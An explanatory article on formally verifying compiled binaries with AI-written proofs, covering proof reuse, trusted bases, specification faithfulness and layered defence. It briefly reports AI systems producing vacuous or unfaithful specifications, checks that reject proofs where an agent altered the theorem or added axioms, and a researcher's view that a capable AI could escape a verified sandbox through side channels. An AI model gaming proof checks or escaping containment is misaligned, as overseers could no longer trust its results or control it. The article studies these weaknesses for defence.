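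Verifying the finished binary gets harder when the optimiser is aggressive. xv6 is compiled from ordinary C, and many of its functions remain separate in the binary. If an optimiser merged hundreds of functions and let each part rely on details of the others, the proof could be divided in fewer places, and each would need a longer specification. The proof could then grow much faster than the code.

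In xv6, the boundary between the kernel and user programs survives any optimisation of the user programs. The kernel's theorem holds whatever program a user runs, because the processor prevents user programs from writing to kernel memory. An AI system could rewrite `echo` in any way without invalidating the proof that the kernel is safe, although the theorem about what `echo` prints would need a new proof.

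### What happens when someone recompiles the program

A new compiler version, a different setting or another round of optimisation produces new bytes, and strictly speaking the old theorem does not apply to them. How much of the proof can be reused depends on how it was built and what changed.

If a function grows by one four-byte instruction, every later function moves by at least four bytes. Calls across that point also change, because RISC-V call instructions store the distance to their target. Proofs that refer to fixed addresses would break throughout the file, but proofs written relative to each function's starting address could mostly remain valid. If the compiler picks different registers inside a function, that function needs a new proof, but its callers don't need new proofs as long as its specification stays the same. If the optimiser has moved work between functions, their specifications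 have to change, and so do the proofs that use them.

If someone proves that the new binary refines the old one, the old theorem carries over and its proof doesn't have to be redone, provided the theorem is about a property of single runs. An optimiser could establish the refinement by supplying a proof with each rewrite. Those proofs would have to cover the binary, because a proof about source code would mean trusting the compiler again.

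Alternatively, agents can prove the new binary correct from scratch. Anthropic took a few weeks to verify 239 programs, which suggests that this is practical for a release that will stay in use for months, but not for every candidate in a search that tries thousands of versions. An optimiser would have to rely on tests during the search and fully prove only the version it selects, as STOKE does for short pieces of code.

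### What people still have to trust

Keles thinks binary proofs solve only a small part of the problem, because the remaining trusted base is huge. It includes the specification, the proof checker, and models of the processor and Linux.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the processor model adopted by RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set. They found a bug in the model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. If the model is wrong, a theorem can be correctly proved from it and still be false of the chip. Their own model of shared memory assumes a stricter order of reads and writes than RISC-V requires, so the theorem does not cover every RISC-V processor. None of these models describes leaks through speculative execution.

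A program that asks Linux for memory or reads a file depends on Linux's response, so Zellic's proof has to assume how Linux responds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich remove this assumption by verifying the operating system together with the programs, but the system they verify is xv6, which is vastly smaller than Linux.

DeepMind's proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, which people need to check. That is a lot of technical material, even though it is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, which no human has to read.

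The proof checkers in Rocq and Lean have both had bugs that could let them accept a proof of a false statement, though a proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident.

The faults in lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents verified in Lean, show how much the choice of boundary matters. kirancodes.me reports that a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow in Lean's runtime. One of the library's main theorems is

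decompress(compress(data)) = data

for data under 1 GB. This theorem says nothing about a malicious file that `compress` would never produce, and no theorem covered the code that reads a ZIP file's headers. A binary-level proof that the program never crashes, for every file under 64 MB, would have had to include both the header-reading code and the runtime. Such a proof would have failed on that file. So these two faults are an argument for verifying the finished binary, although only for a test program that opens ZIP files in the first place.

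### Whether anyone has proved the right theorem

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the software verification company Runtime Verification, argues that when AI systems write proofs, the model of a program may not match the program, and the specification may not express what people wanted.

Evidence that a model can fail to match its program comes from AI systems that read source code and write a description of it. When researchers asked Claude to model the software Etcd, it essentially reproduced a specification from a well-known paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

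Binary verification largely avoids this problem because the theorem is about the program's actual bytes. Only the machine and its surroundings need a model, and the same model can be used for many programs, so it is worth testing thoroughly. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a model and the real system on the same generated inputs. In a separate part of Anthropic's work, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that in a test of more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter agreed with standard Python 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases.

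The criticism about specifications applies fully to binary proofs. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 · 5 = 45. The system wrote a theorem in which *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false conclusion can be proved. A theorem about a binary could fail in the same way if its assumptions about Linux contradicted one another. In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

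Keles argues more broadly that a person can easily check a bug report, but a claim that a program is correct for every input depends on definitions that are hard to check. When proofs took experts years, the experts' reputations and long peer review gave readers some reason to assume the theorem was worth proving. Agents now produce far more proofs than reviewers can examine. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which system they have proved. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) does this for a system that generates proofs that RISC-V programs ran correctly. The system's developers had announced a project to verify all its core components, and Gunton explains that the work established strong properties for certain parts.

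This rule is sensible, and the binary-level projects mostly follow it. Keles credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their limits and their trusted base. But caveats help only readers who can judge them, and few users of libexpat or Signal could.

### Safeguards and other layers of defence

Some safeguards against flawed proofs are automatic. According to Keles, Lean's comparator is becoming the standard tool for validating a new proof. Such tools, like Trivet's own checks, reject a proof if the agent has changed the theorem or added an axiom. DeepMind's system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

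Testing can help show whether the approved specification is useful. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem restricts what xv6 may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does produce output. DeepMind's researchers tried their method on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the method identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specification excludes at least some real attacks.

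Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, treats verification as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification accurately describes the world, and attackers can still use side channels. Dougherty thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could probably escape even a formally verified sandbox by such a route. Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to make the specification match the world than fully accept layered defence.

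The results of these projects fit Dougherty's position better. Fuzzing found the faults in lean-zip that its proofs did not cover, and proofs found hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzing had already tested.
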